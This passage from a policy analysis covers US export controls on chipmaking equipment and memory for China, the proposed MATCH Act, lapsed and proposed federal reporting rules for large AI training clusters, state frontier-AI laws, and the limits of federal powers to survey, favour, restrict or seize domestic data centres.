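China could avoid all these checks by making its own AI chips, so the United States also restricts the machines and memory it would need. The December 2024 rule extended the foreign direct product approach to chipmaking equipment. It covers certain foreign machines made with American technology, software or tools, and machines with essential components, such as chips, that nobody could produce without American technology. Modern lithography machines contain many chips, so the principle applies to much of the equipment made by Dutch and Japanese companies.

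In practice, the United States has left much of the licensing to its allies. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and extended its curbs to the best DUV machines in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The United States licensed two other ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, until September 2024, when the Dutch government took over after updating its own controls.

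Allied countries restrict maintenance less than the United States does. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service equipment there, even where their governments would no longer allow them to sell the same machine new.

Chinese companies bought heavily while they could, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. China had 343 of the company's DUV machines at the start of 2026, while its own industry can build only about five a year, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*. At that rate, replacing the imported machines would take almost seventy years, though Chinese toolmakers will presumably speed up. In 2021 they had less than 10 per cent of their home market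 for chipmaking equipment of all kinds, and by 2026 they had more than 25 per cent.

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes AI chips with DUV machines by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another. Small alignment errors add up, and industry insiders think only about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. At that rate, SMIC has to process about twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which concludes that the equipment controls raise the cost of making chips at scale.

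Memory may be the tighter constraint. The December 2024 rule restricted exports of certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which comes from South Korea. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The success of the American policy therefore depends heavily on the South Korean government and two South Korean companies. Chinese memory makers are improving. In September 2026, CXMT began mass-producing a newer generation of ordinary memory without EUV machines.

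Allied companies lose sales when the controls are enforced. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's industrial scale alone and needs a coalition large enough to give allied firms a market outside China. On this view, the allies are unlikely to keep giving up Chinese customers unless they get something in return.

China has leverage as well. JPMorganChase lists control over critical points in the hardware supply chain among China's strengths in AI. China refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, which go into chips, motors and precision machinery, and it has restricted exports of both. In 2025 Trump agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended US export controls to the affiliates of Chinese companies already subject to them, as part of a truce in which China postponed new limits on rare earths. China's control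 of raw materials had helped it win some relief from American export controls.

### Who would lose more if the supply broke down?

In an October 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The study modelled a shock to Taiwan's production and a decoupling of the American and Chinese economies. China's greater exposure is not surprising, because it assembles a large share of the world's electronics.

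The study traces chips through *input-output tables*, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. For example, a carmaker may buy few chips itself but many braking systems. The brake maker buys circuit boards, and the board maker buys chips from Taiwan. Ordinary trade statistics show only that last purchase. With an input-output table, an analyst can trace the whole chain and count those chips towards the carmaker's dependence on Taiwan.

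*Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) used the same kind of data to study American industry as a whole. It found that American industry depends on foreign suppliers, and on China in particular, much more than conventional trade data suggest. The United States therefore looks vulnerable in other goods when judged by the same method that makes China look vulnerable in chips.

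Models of this type usually assume that each industry keeps needing the same mix of inputs. This is reasonable for the first months of a crisis, when a factory cannot redesign its products, but less so after several years, when companies have found other suppliers. The tables also measure inputs in money, so a cheap chip counts for little even if a car cannot leave the factory without it. The ratio of 2.7 is best read as a rough comparison of how heavily the two economies depend on chips, and is little help in predicting which country would end up with more AI compute.

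Insurance Journal published a separate estimate for a war over Taiwan. In the first year, China's economic output would fall by 11 per cent and America's by 6.6 per cent, a ratio of about 1.7. The two ratios need not match, because a war would disrupt much more than chips. South Korea and Japan, two of the countries whose companies the American controls rely on, would lose more than China, at 23 per cent and 14.7 per cent respectively. The European Union would lose 10.9 per cent.

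Decoupling would also be expensive for American chip companies. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for ITIF, models a complete break with China and estimates that US firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion. The report argues for minimal chip controls, and its model assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule. If Washington did use it, allied firms could pick up less of the lost business, which would reduce the competitive threat to American companies but give the allies more reason to object.

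### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers of Congress in April 2026. The bill would press allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment equivalent to American ones. It would also write the existing American controls into law, so that a future president could not drop them without Congress.

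The House version of the bill would bar sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. An early draft also covered cryogenic etching tools, but an amendment removed them. The bill also names five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Restrictions on equipment, spare parts and technical support would automatically cover all their factories and subsidiaries, whereas BIS now judges affiliates case by case.

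The Senate version of the bill would give the US government 150 days after enactment to get comparable controls from its allies, with a possible extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If negotiations failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on foreign manufacturers itself.

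Maintenance may matter more than new sales, at least at first. Printing a pattern in several passes wears machines out faster and requires precise alignment, so a factory without replacement parts and software updates could gradually lose production. Early versions of the bill would have stopped ASML from servicing the restricted machines. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators softened this, so companies would instead need American permission. The effect of this change would depend on how many applications BIS grants.

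Opponents of the MATCH Act doubt that China would lose the most from it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. Revenue from China helps toolmakers pay for the research that keeps them ahead. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. If ASML left, a Chinese rival could hire its local engineers and take its machines apart to study them. The ban would also affect products unrelated to AI, since China uses DUV machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type common in cars and consumer electronics.

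Several of these drawbacks, though real, also support the backers' case. China is already developing its own tools under the present controls, and the DUV machines it has bought since 2022 are now making AI chips. Amuse on X raises the harder objection that Congress would weaken Trump's negotiating position with allies by fixing in advance what they must concede and by when. Current law requires the president to seek consistent allied controls only "to the extent possible", which allowed the deals that kept EUV machines out of China.

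The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said so in Beijing on 25 November, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The European Union has also objected.

By early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which removed the last obstacle to its inclusion, according to Eastland's sources. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century, and Trump had to sign it. If he signed it by the end of December and Washington used the full 240 days, ASML would not face the new American restrictions until about August 2027.

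## What must the owners of large clusters report to the US government?

The US government appears to have no general requirement that owners of large training clusters report them. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report the largest clusters, but President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. US export rules apply to AI chips made in Taiwan and sold to foreign buyers, but they put few duties on an American company that installs the same chips in the United States. Some states now require developers to report on the safety of their models, and bills in Congress would require data centres to report their electricity and water use.

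### The order of October 2023

Section 4.2 of the White House's *EO 14110* gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require two kinds of report. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models would have to describe their training plans, their protection of the model weights and the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Any company, person or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster would have to report it, along with its location and total computing power.

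The order required companies to report a large cluster whatever they used it for, even if they only rented the chips to others. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a large cluster meant machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Owners had to provide only information and did not need federal permission to build.

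Commerce's export control office, BIS, sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote later that year that major AI developers and compute providers had responded. Their answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were. A survey also misses any company that officials don't know to ask.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

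In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the survey into a standing duty that would fall on every company above a limit, whether or not BIS had heard of it. The draft, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024), had two triggers:

- conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 300 Gbit/s

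The networking figure was three times the one in the order, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) pointed out. BIS did not explain the increase. The higher figure would have left out older equipment, since servers with Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, typically had links of 200 Gbit/s, while H100 servers have links of 400 Gbit/s.

BIS also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It counted machines together if they were "transitively connected", so A and C belong to one cluster if both connect to B, even without a direct link between them. A company that joined two campuses with a fast enough link might therefore have had to count them as one cluster, much as the export rule of November 2026 now counts linked data centres together.

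Suppose an American company had planned to switch on a cluster of 120,000 H100s on 1 September. Notifications were due in the middle of January, April, July and October, and each had to cover the next six months. The company would have had to email BIS by 15 April, four and a half months ahead. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. Once the company had nothing new to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

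The draft required questions on four topics, all about models: training activities, custody of the weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. The order had required owners to report a cluster's location, but the draft did not list it among the four topics. BIS could add questions, and Wilson Sonsini expected it to ask about cluster ownership and hardware capacity.

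The duty to report depended more on the company's nationality than on where the machines were. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, individuals in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. An American company's cluster in Asia could therefore be covered if one of those branches owned it. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is legally a separate company and seems not to have been covered.

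Owners and users would have reported separately. At Stargate Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, Oracle would presumably have reported the cluster, and OpenAI would have reported any run above 10²⁶ operations. The draft did not require either company to name the other in its notification, so BIS would have had to connect the two through its questions.

BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. Under the existing rules for BIS surveys, which Mayer Brown cites, a company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risked up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial compared with the $7 billion of hardware in a cluster, so only the threat of prosecution or a subpoena could have been a deterrent.

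### How large is a cluster at the limit?

The draft did not specify the bit length of the operations it counted. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the count depends on which length is used.

- At 16-bit precision: 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100s
- At 8-bit precision: 10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 H100s

BIS did settle two other questions about how to count operations. Chipmakers often advertise speeds with *sparsity*, a technique that skips some multiplications by zero and can double the rated figure. The draft excluded it. The draft also counted a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as two operations, as the industry does. If BIS had counted the pair as one, a cluster would have needed twice as many chips to reach the limit.

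At 40 per cent of its rated speed, a cluster exactly at the reporting limit would reach the model limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A cluster of 30,000 H100s, well below the cluster limit at either precision, would need about 96 days at 16 bits. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the training run. The owner of a cluster of 100,000 or more H100s would have had to report it even if it was used only to answer users' questions.

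In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded either limit. Citing Epoch AI's researchers, it said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model limit. By March 2025 Colossus had twice the speed set by the cluster limit, and at the end of November 2026 each of the five largest sites on Epoch AI's list had the computing power of more than 750,000 H100s.

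The 99 sites on that list have a mean IT power of about 159 megawatts, enough for some 109,000 H100s, so even an average site is now close to the reporting threshold. BIS expected to update the thresholds as technology advanced. Without an update, a rule meant for a few exceptional projects would by now have covered many ordinary ones, although some of these sites are abroad and a site can contain several clusters.

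### A survey power from 1950

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records from "any person", inspect premises and take sworn testimony, where this is necessary or appropriate for administering the act. These powers expressly extend to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order, EO 13603, had passed them to the Commerce Department, which passed them on to BIS.

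BIS already used section 705 to survey critical industries about employment, supply chains, finances and research. To bring AI under the same heading, it had to show a connection with defence, which it did roughly as follows:

1. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and more capable models could improve these products.
2. The government therefore needs to know how many American companies are building such models or have the hardware to do so, in case it has to stimulate their development.
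3. A model that behaves unpredictably, or that an enemy can disable or manipulate, is of little use to the armed forces, so the government also needs to know about safety tests and security.
4. Adversaries may use similar models to develop weapons, and the government has to prepare defence companies for that.

The first two steps justify an inventory of clusters fairly easily. A government can survey data centres for much the same reason that it surveys shipyards to learn how many ships the country can build. Asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is further from an ordinary industrial survey, because the question concerns the danger of the product more than the capacity to make it. BIS could point out that the act defines national defence broadly, to include homeland security, energy production and space. But the act was an indirect legal basis for a rule that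 was partly about safety.

Because BIS used section 705, it would also have had to treat the answers as confidential business information. It could have published them only if the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. The reports would have given federal officials a better view of American clusters, but the public would still have had to rely on indirect evidence, such as the number of cooling fans.

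### The objections

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected first to the draft's use of compute thresholds. The general difficulty with such thresholds is that a fairly small training run can produce a very capable model, as AlphaFold 2 illustrates, and a developer with better methods can get the same abilities from less compute. The order had set a lower limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which BIS left to a separate survey.

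A computing threshold is practical because a company can apply it before training starts. The company knows how many chips it will use and for how long, but it learns what the model can do only by testing it. A report due months in advance therefore has to be triggered by planned computing use. This argument supports a reporting requirement better than a ban, because a reporting requirement that catches a harmless project by mistake only adds paperwork.

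Mayer Brown read the proposal as a way to let BIS see activity that might justify licensing controls later, and expected the reports to shape further regulation. A developer that opposes licensing therefore had a reason to oppose reporting, even if the reports cost little to prepare. Wilson Sonsini saw a more welcome possibility in the proposal, that the government might use the information to direct funding to AI developers.

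Collecting the information also creates a risk, because a file showing where the largest clusters are, who holds the weights and how each company protects them would be very useful to a spy. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

Some commenters wanted less reporting, but the think tank IAPS, in *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, proposed adding a voluntary channel for reports from individual employees and third parties. Under the BIS draft, the government would have got its information from the companies it was trying to observe. How officials could check such reports is a separate problem.

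### What survived the revocation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order through EO 14148 (Federal Register, 2026). This removed the instruction on which BIS had based its proposal. The proposal had not become binding before then. In November 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as proposed but not enacted.

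BIS does not seem to have revived the draft. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three important actions for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. It also mentions planned changes to the regulations that would have covered the cluster reports, but its example is again copper. The statement covers only the department's main priorities, so the omission does not prove that BIS formally withdrew the draft.

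On this evidence, there was probably no general federal duty to report a training cluster in early December 2026. A company can build one above the old limit in the United States without notifying BIS, although it may need local permits and a grid connection. The monthly reports required by US export rules concern chips in five foreign countries.

BIS's underlying power to survey companies comes from the Defense Production Act and EO 13603, both older than Biden's order, and the Commerce statement still lists industrial surveys among BIS's functions. BIS could in principle send AI companies another questionnaire without a new order on AI, as long as section 705 of the act was in force at the time. That section expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

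The Trump administration has so far asked developers to cooperate voluntarily and has focused on models. EO 14409 of June 2026 invites companies to submit advanced models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Developers have finished most of a model's training by then, so these submissions give officials little advance notice of a large new cluster.

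### The draft rule for cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a separate rule in January 2024 for American companies that rent out computing capacity. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made them verify the identity of their foreign customers. The idea came from EO 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order told Commerce to propose identity checks because foreign hackers were using rented American servers.

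Biden's order added AI to that plan. Cloud providers would have to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce chose its own test, this meant a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass the same information to the provider, which would give it to the government. The resellers would also have to verify customers' identities and keep records of their names, means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses from which they logged in.

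A rule like this would have given the government reports from cluster owners that linked particular customers to particular training runs, which a register of clusters does not do. The reports would have left out domestic customers, so an American developer renting an American cluster would not have appeared in them, however large its model.

Companies complained about the cost. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* summarises arguments that providers already had safeguards against abuse and that honest foreign developers would move to non-American providers to avoid the checks. Some commenters wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure duties, and others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and providers. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) points out that most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses.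 Their size matters more for identity checks, which would also apply to ordinary web hosting, than for reports on huge training runs, which few small companies could host.

The objection that customers would leave was also stronger for ordinary hosting than for frontier training. A foreign company can rent a small server almost anywhere, but in 2024 it would have found it much harder to rent 100,000 H100s from a non-American company.

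Akin expected BIS to issue a final rule, but in March 2025 AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the draft as proposed. The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The basis for the identity checks may remain, because the 2026 Federal Register notice lists EO 13984 among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency and describes only Biden's order as revoked.

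A draft House bill of January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to impose identity checks on cloud customers. The checks are meant to find out whether certain foreign entities are using American data centres to train AI models. The bill's drafters evidently did not think existing rules gave the government this information.

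### What developers and data centres report instead

Some states have filled part of the gap with their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers' models and safety.

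California law thus keeps Biden's limit for models but not his limit for clusters. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Under the present California law, a company that owns a huge cluster but trains no frontier model of its own does not have to report anything about the cluster.

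Federal interest in data centres is mostly about energy. The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, surveys data centres on their energy use. Several bills would go further and require reports on individual sites.

Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S. 5054, would cover every data centre with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it does AI work. According to King & Spalding, the required disclosures would include monthly water use and its source, electricity consumption, on-site generation, greenhouse gas emissions, backup generators with their fuel and running hours, and the distance from the property line. Operators would have to file estimates for a new site at least 180 days before it opened. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would publish the data every year.

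Warner's bill would impose much stricter penalties than the BIS proposal, up to $50,000 a day for negligent failures to report and up to $100,000 a day for deliberate ones. It would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented a required disclosure, which could matter a good deal because contracts in the industry are often secret. But the bill does not specify which federal agency would collect the penalties in states that choose not to enforce the law.

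The other main bill, H.R. 9183, comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán. It would apply to a facility, or a connected group of facilities, above 50 megawatts that houses equipment for training or running AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that operators would have to describe the "full range of environmental impacts" to the EPA each year. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. It could fine an operator whose report was six months late, but the bill doesn't set an amount. Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version, S. 4727. A 2024 predecessor would have made reporting voluntary.

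| Measure | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Publicity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second; model above 10²⁶ operations | Clusters' existence, location and power; models' training, security and tests | Commerce Department | Confidential | Revoked January 2025, after one survey |
| BIS proposal | Same limits, with faster networking | Quarterly notifications, then answers to questions | BIS | Confidential | No sign of a final rule |
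| Draft cloud rule | Foreign customers; large training runs by them | Customer's identity; existence of the run | Cloud provider, and Commerce for training runs | Not public | No sign of a final rule |
| State frontier laws | Developing a frontier model (above 10²⁶ operations in California) | Risk management and safety incidents | State authorities and the public | Partly public | California's in force; New York's from January 2027 |
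| Federal energy surveys | Selection by the agency | Energy use | Energy Information Administration | Mainly as statistics | In use |
| S. 5054 | 25 megawatts or more, AI or not | Electricity, water, backup power, land use | Energy Department and EPA | Public | Not passed |
| H.R. 9183 | More than 50 megawatts, with AI equipment | Environmental impacts | EPA | Public, except confidential business data | In committee |

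Neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. Barragán's party will then control the House, and she sits on one of the two committees that received her bill. The data-centre bill that has come furthest, H.R. 9340, is about who pays for grid upgrades. The House passed it 417 to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

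Warner has also proposed a public register of frontier models in a separate bill, S. 5061. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. It defines a frontier model by what the model can do and has no compute threshold, so it avoids the objection to the BIS proposal. For the same reason, officials would not learn about a cluster under the bill until somebody had built a dangerous model on it.

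### What electricity and water data leave out

The energy bills would cover much smaller sites than Biden's order. A 25-megawatt data centre has about 19 megawatts for computing, enough for some 13,000 H100s, and a 50-megawatt one could hold twice as many. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 190 megawatts for the whole facility. The owner of almost any American cluster above the order's limit would therefore have to file environmental reports if either bill became law.

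Those reports would help outsiders estimate the size of a cluster. Under S. 5054, analysts could look up electricity use and backup capacity on a federal website instead of relying on local permits and satellite images. They would also have an estimate for each new site six months before it opened. Reports under H.R. 9183 would also show that a site contains AI equipment.

Electricity reports would still leave it unclear what the equipment does. Suppose a site reports using 1.3 terawatt-hours in a year, an average of 150 megawatts. After cooling and other overheads, about 115 megawatts would be left for computing, enough for about 79,000 H100s, or perhaps 136,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were newer. At the lower number and the usual 40 per cent of rated speed, the site would perform about 10²⁷ operations in the year. The same electricity figure could result from one training run of that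 size, ten runs at the old reporting limit, or a year of answering users' questions with no training at all.

Water use is an even worse guide. Two sites with identical chips can use very different amounts, because some cooling systems evaporate water and others recirculate it.

The operator that files the report may not know who is using the chips or for what. An environmental report on Helios, where Microsoft uses CoreWeave's chips, could be complete and accurate without naming Microsoft, its cloud customers or any model they were training.

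## What powers does the US government have over clusters at home?

A government can have four kinds of power over a cluster: to *know* about it, to *favour* its owner, to *restrict* what happens on it and to *take it over*. US federal law offers many ways to gather information and grant favours, but even complete reports would not let officials stop the work on a cluster. Most of the restrictions apply only when a foreign party is involved or electricity is short, and no statute clearly lets a president seize a cluster.

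| Power | Tool | Trigger | Use on AI infrastructure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know | Surveys, competition inquiries, subpoenas | Defence, competition or oversight | 2024 inquiries into developers and cloud companies | One-off and mostly confidential |
| Favour | Federal land, faster permits | A developer applies | Four Energy Department sites on offer | Builders can use private land |
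| Favour | Contracts, equity stakes | A company wants public money | Contracts with developers; a stake in Intel | The company can decline |
| Restrict | Defence priority orders | A national defence need | No known case | Secure computing time but cannot ban a training run |
| Restrict | Emergency economic powers | A foreign threat and a foreign interest | Draft identity checks for cloud customers | Do not reach purely American dealings |
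| Restrict | Foreign investment review | A foreign buyer | A cryptocurrency mine in Wyoming | Does not reach American owners |
| Restrict | Emergency grid orders | An electricity shortage | Data centres' backup generators, January 2026 | Temporary |
| Take over | Selective Service Act of 1948 | Refusal of a military order | No known case | Covers only goods for the armed forces |

### Information and favours

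Like the Commerce Department with its survey power, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress can make companies answer questions. In January 2024 the Commission, which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to explain their partnerships. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies, data centres and chips among the subjects Democrats have promised to investigate.

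The government can influence companies by attaching conditions to the help it gives them, such as the use of federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. As the landlord, it could require tenants to follow security rules or give it a share of the computing time. A company that builds on private land avoids those terms, although it may still need federal environmental permits.

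An energy bill before the Senate would weaken the government's power to use permits to control clusters. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would set deadlines for environmental reviews and make data centres pay the transmission costs they create. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), it would also limit a later administration's ability to reverse or block approved projects. Trump supports the bill, but the investment firm TD Cowen lowered its estimate of the bill's chance of passing from 40 to 25 per cent after the November election, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. Some Democrats think it would encourage too much construction.

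Federal contracts are small by industry standards. In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading developers, less than 3 per cent of the cost of the hardware in the first Colossus. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of its models, and threatened to cancel the company's contract and invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Four months later, Anthropic was renting capacity at Colossus 2.

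The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for subsidies that Congress had already approved. The stake came without a seat on the board, and Intel supplies chips to the companies that operate clusters. A similar stake in one of those operators, such as Oracle or Amazon, would give officials a vote at shareholders' meetings but no say over which models run on the company's chips.

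### Going to the front of the queue

The Defense Production Act's strongest tool is the *priority order*, which puts a government purchase ahead of a company's other business. If the Pentagon wanted 50,000 H100-equivalents at Stargate Abilene for three months, it could send Oracle one. Oracle would probably have to accept the order on its usual terms and fill it before serving OpenAI. The act would protect Oracle if OpenAI brought a claim over the delay. OpenAI would lose about 5 per cent of the site's capacity and could use the rest as it liked.

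A priority order is therefore a poor way to stop a dangerous training run. The act also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, which is closer to controlling who can use computing power. But he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption.

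Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the act a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. Trump has used it this year for munitions (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*) and for oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). Neither case is a precedent for commandeering a data centre, because both relied on cooperation. The munitions memo provided for voluntary agreements between companies and the government, and the oil memo provided for financial incentives.

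The act was probably still in force in early December 2026, but due to expire soon. Congress let most of it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and has renewed it for short periods since. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft for a stopgap law, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December. Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). His use of the act for oil on 22 October also suggests that the extension took effect.

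If Congress misses the December deadline, the survey power will lapse and agencies will be unable to issue new priority contracts. They could arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Foreign investment review and the rules for voluntary agreements would continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists them among the few provisions without an expiry date.

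### Restrictions that need a foreigner or a power cut

The president's emergency economic powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The draft identity checks for cloud customers rested on this act. The act might cover G42's use of the Lake Mariner site in New York State, but it does not apply when an American developer rents from an American owner. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs.

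Foreign investment review has a similar gap, because it does not cover American owners. A committee of federal agencies examines foreign purchases of American businesses and of some land near military bases, and the president can block or undo a deal. In May 2024 President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell a cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and to remove its equipment. A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of specialised processors, so the case is a fairly close precedent for an AI cluster.

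Electricity rules do apply to American owners. In a shortage, the Energy Secretary can issue emergency orders under the Federal Power Act. During a winter storm in January 2026, he authorised grid operators to call on data centres' backup generators. States and utilities have more control than the federal government over ordinary grid connections. Texas, for example, paused grid approvals. Under a 2025 state law, its grid operator can also make new users of 75 megawatts or more reduce their demand in an emergency. Such a rule could shut down a training run, but only because the grid was short of power, not because the model was dangerous.

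### Why a president cannot simply seize the machines

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed in their jobs but answered to the government. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, known as the Steel Seizure case.

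Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's authority to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for requisitioning property at the time of the seizure, but Truman had not used it, and his lawyers called it too slow for the crisis.

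Courts now mostly rely on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. If Congress had said nothing, the president's power was uncertain and depended on the circumstances.

No statute specifically authorizes a president to seize Colossus 2 or order its owner to switch it off. A president who did so would argue that Congress had been silent. The owner would reply that Congress had once granted a power to requisition property and then taken it away. The Conference Board, a business research group, notes that several of the Defense Production Act's original sections soon expired, and the requisition power was among them. A court might still defer to the president in a real emergency, but there has been no clear case of a court doing so over private industrial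 property since 1952, despite three wars.

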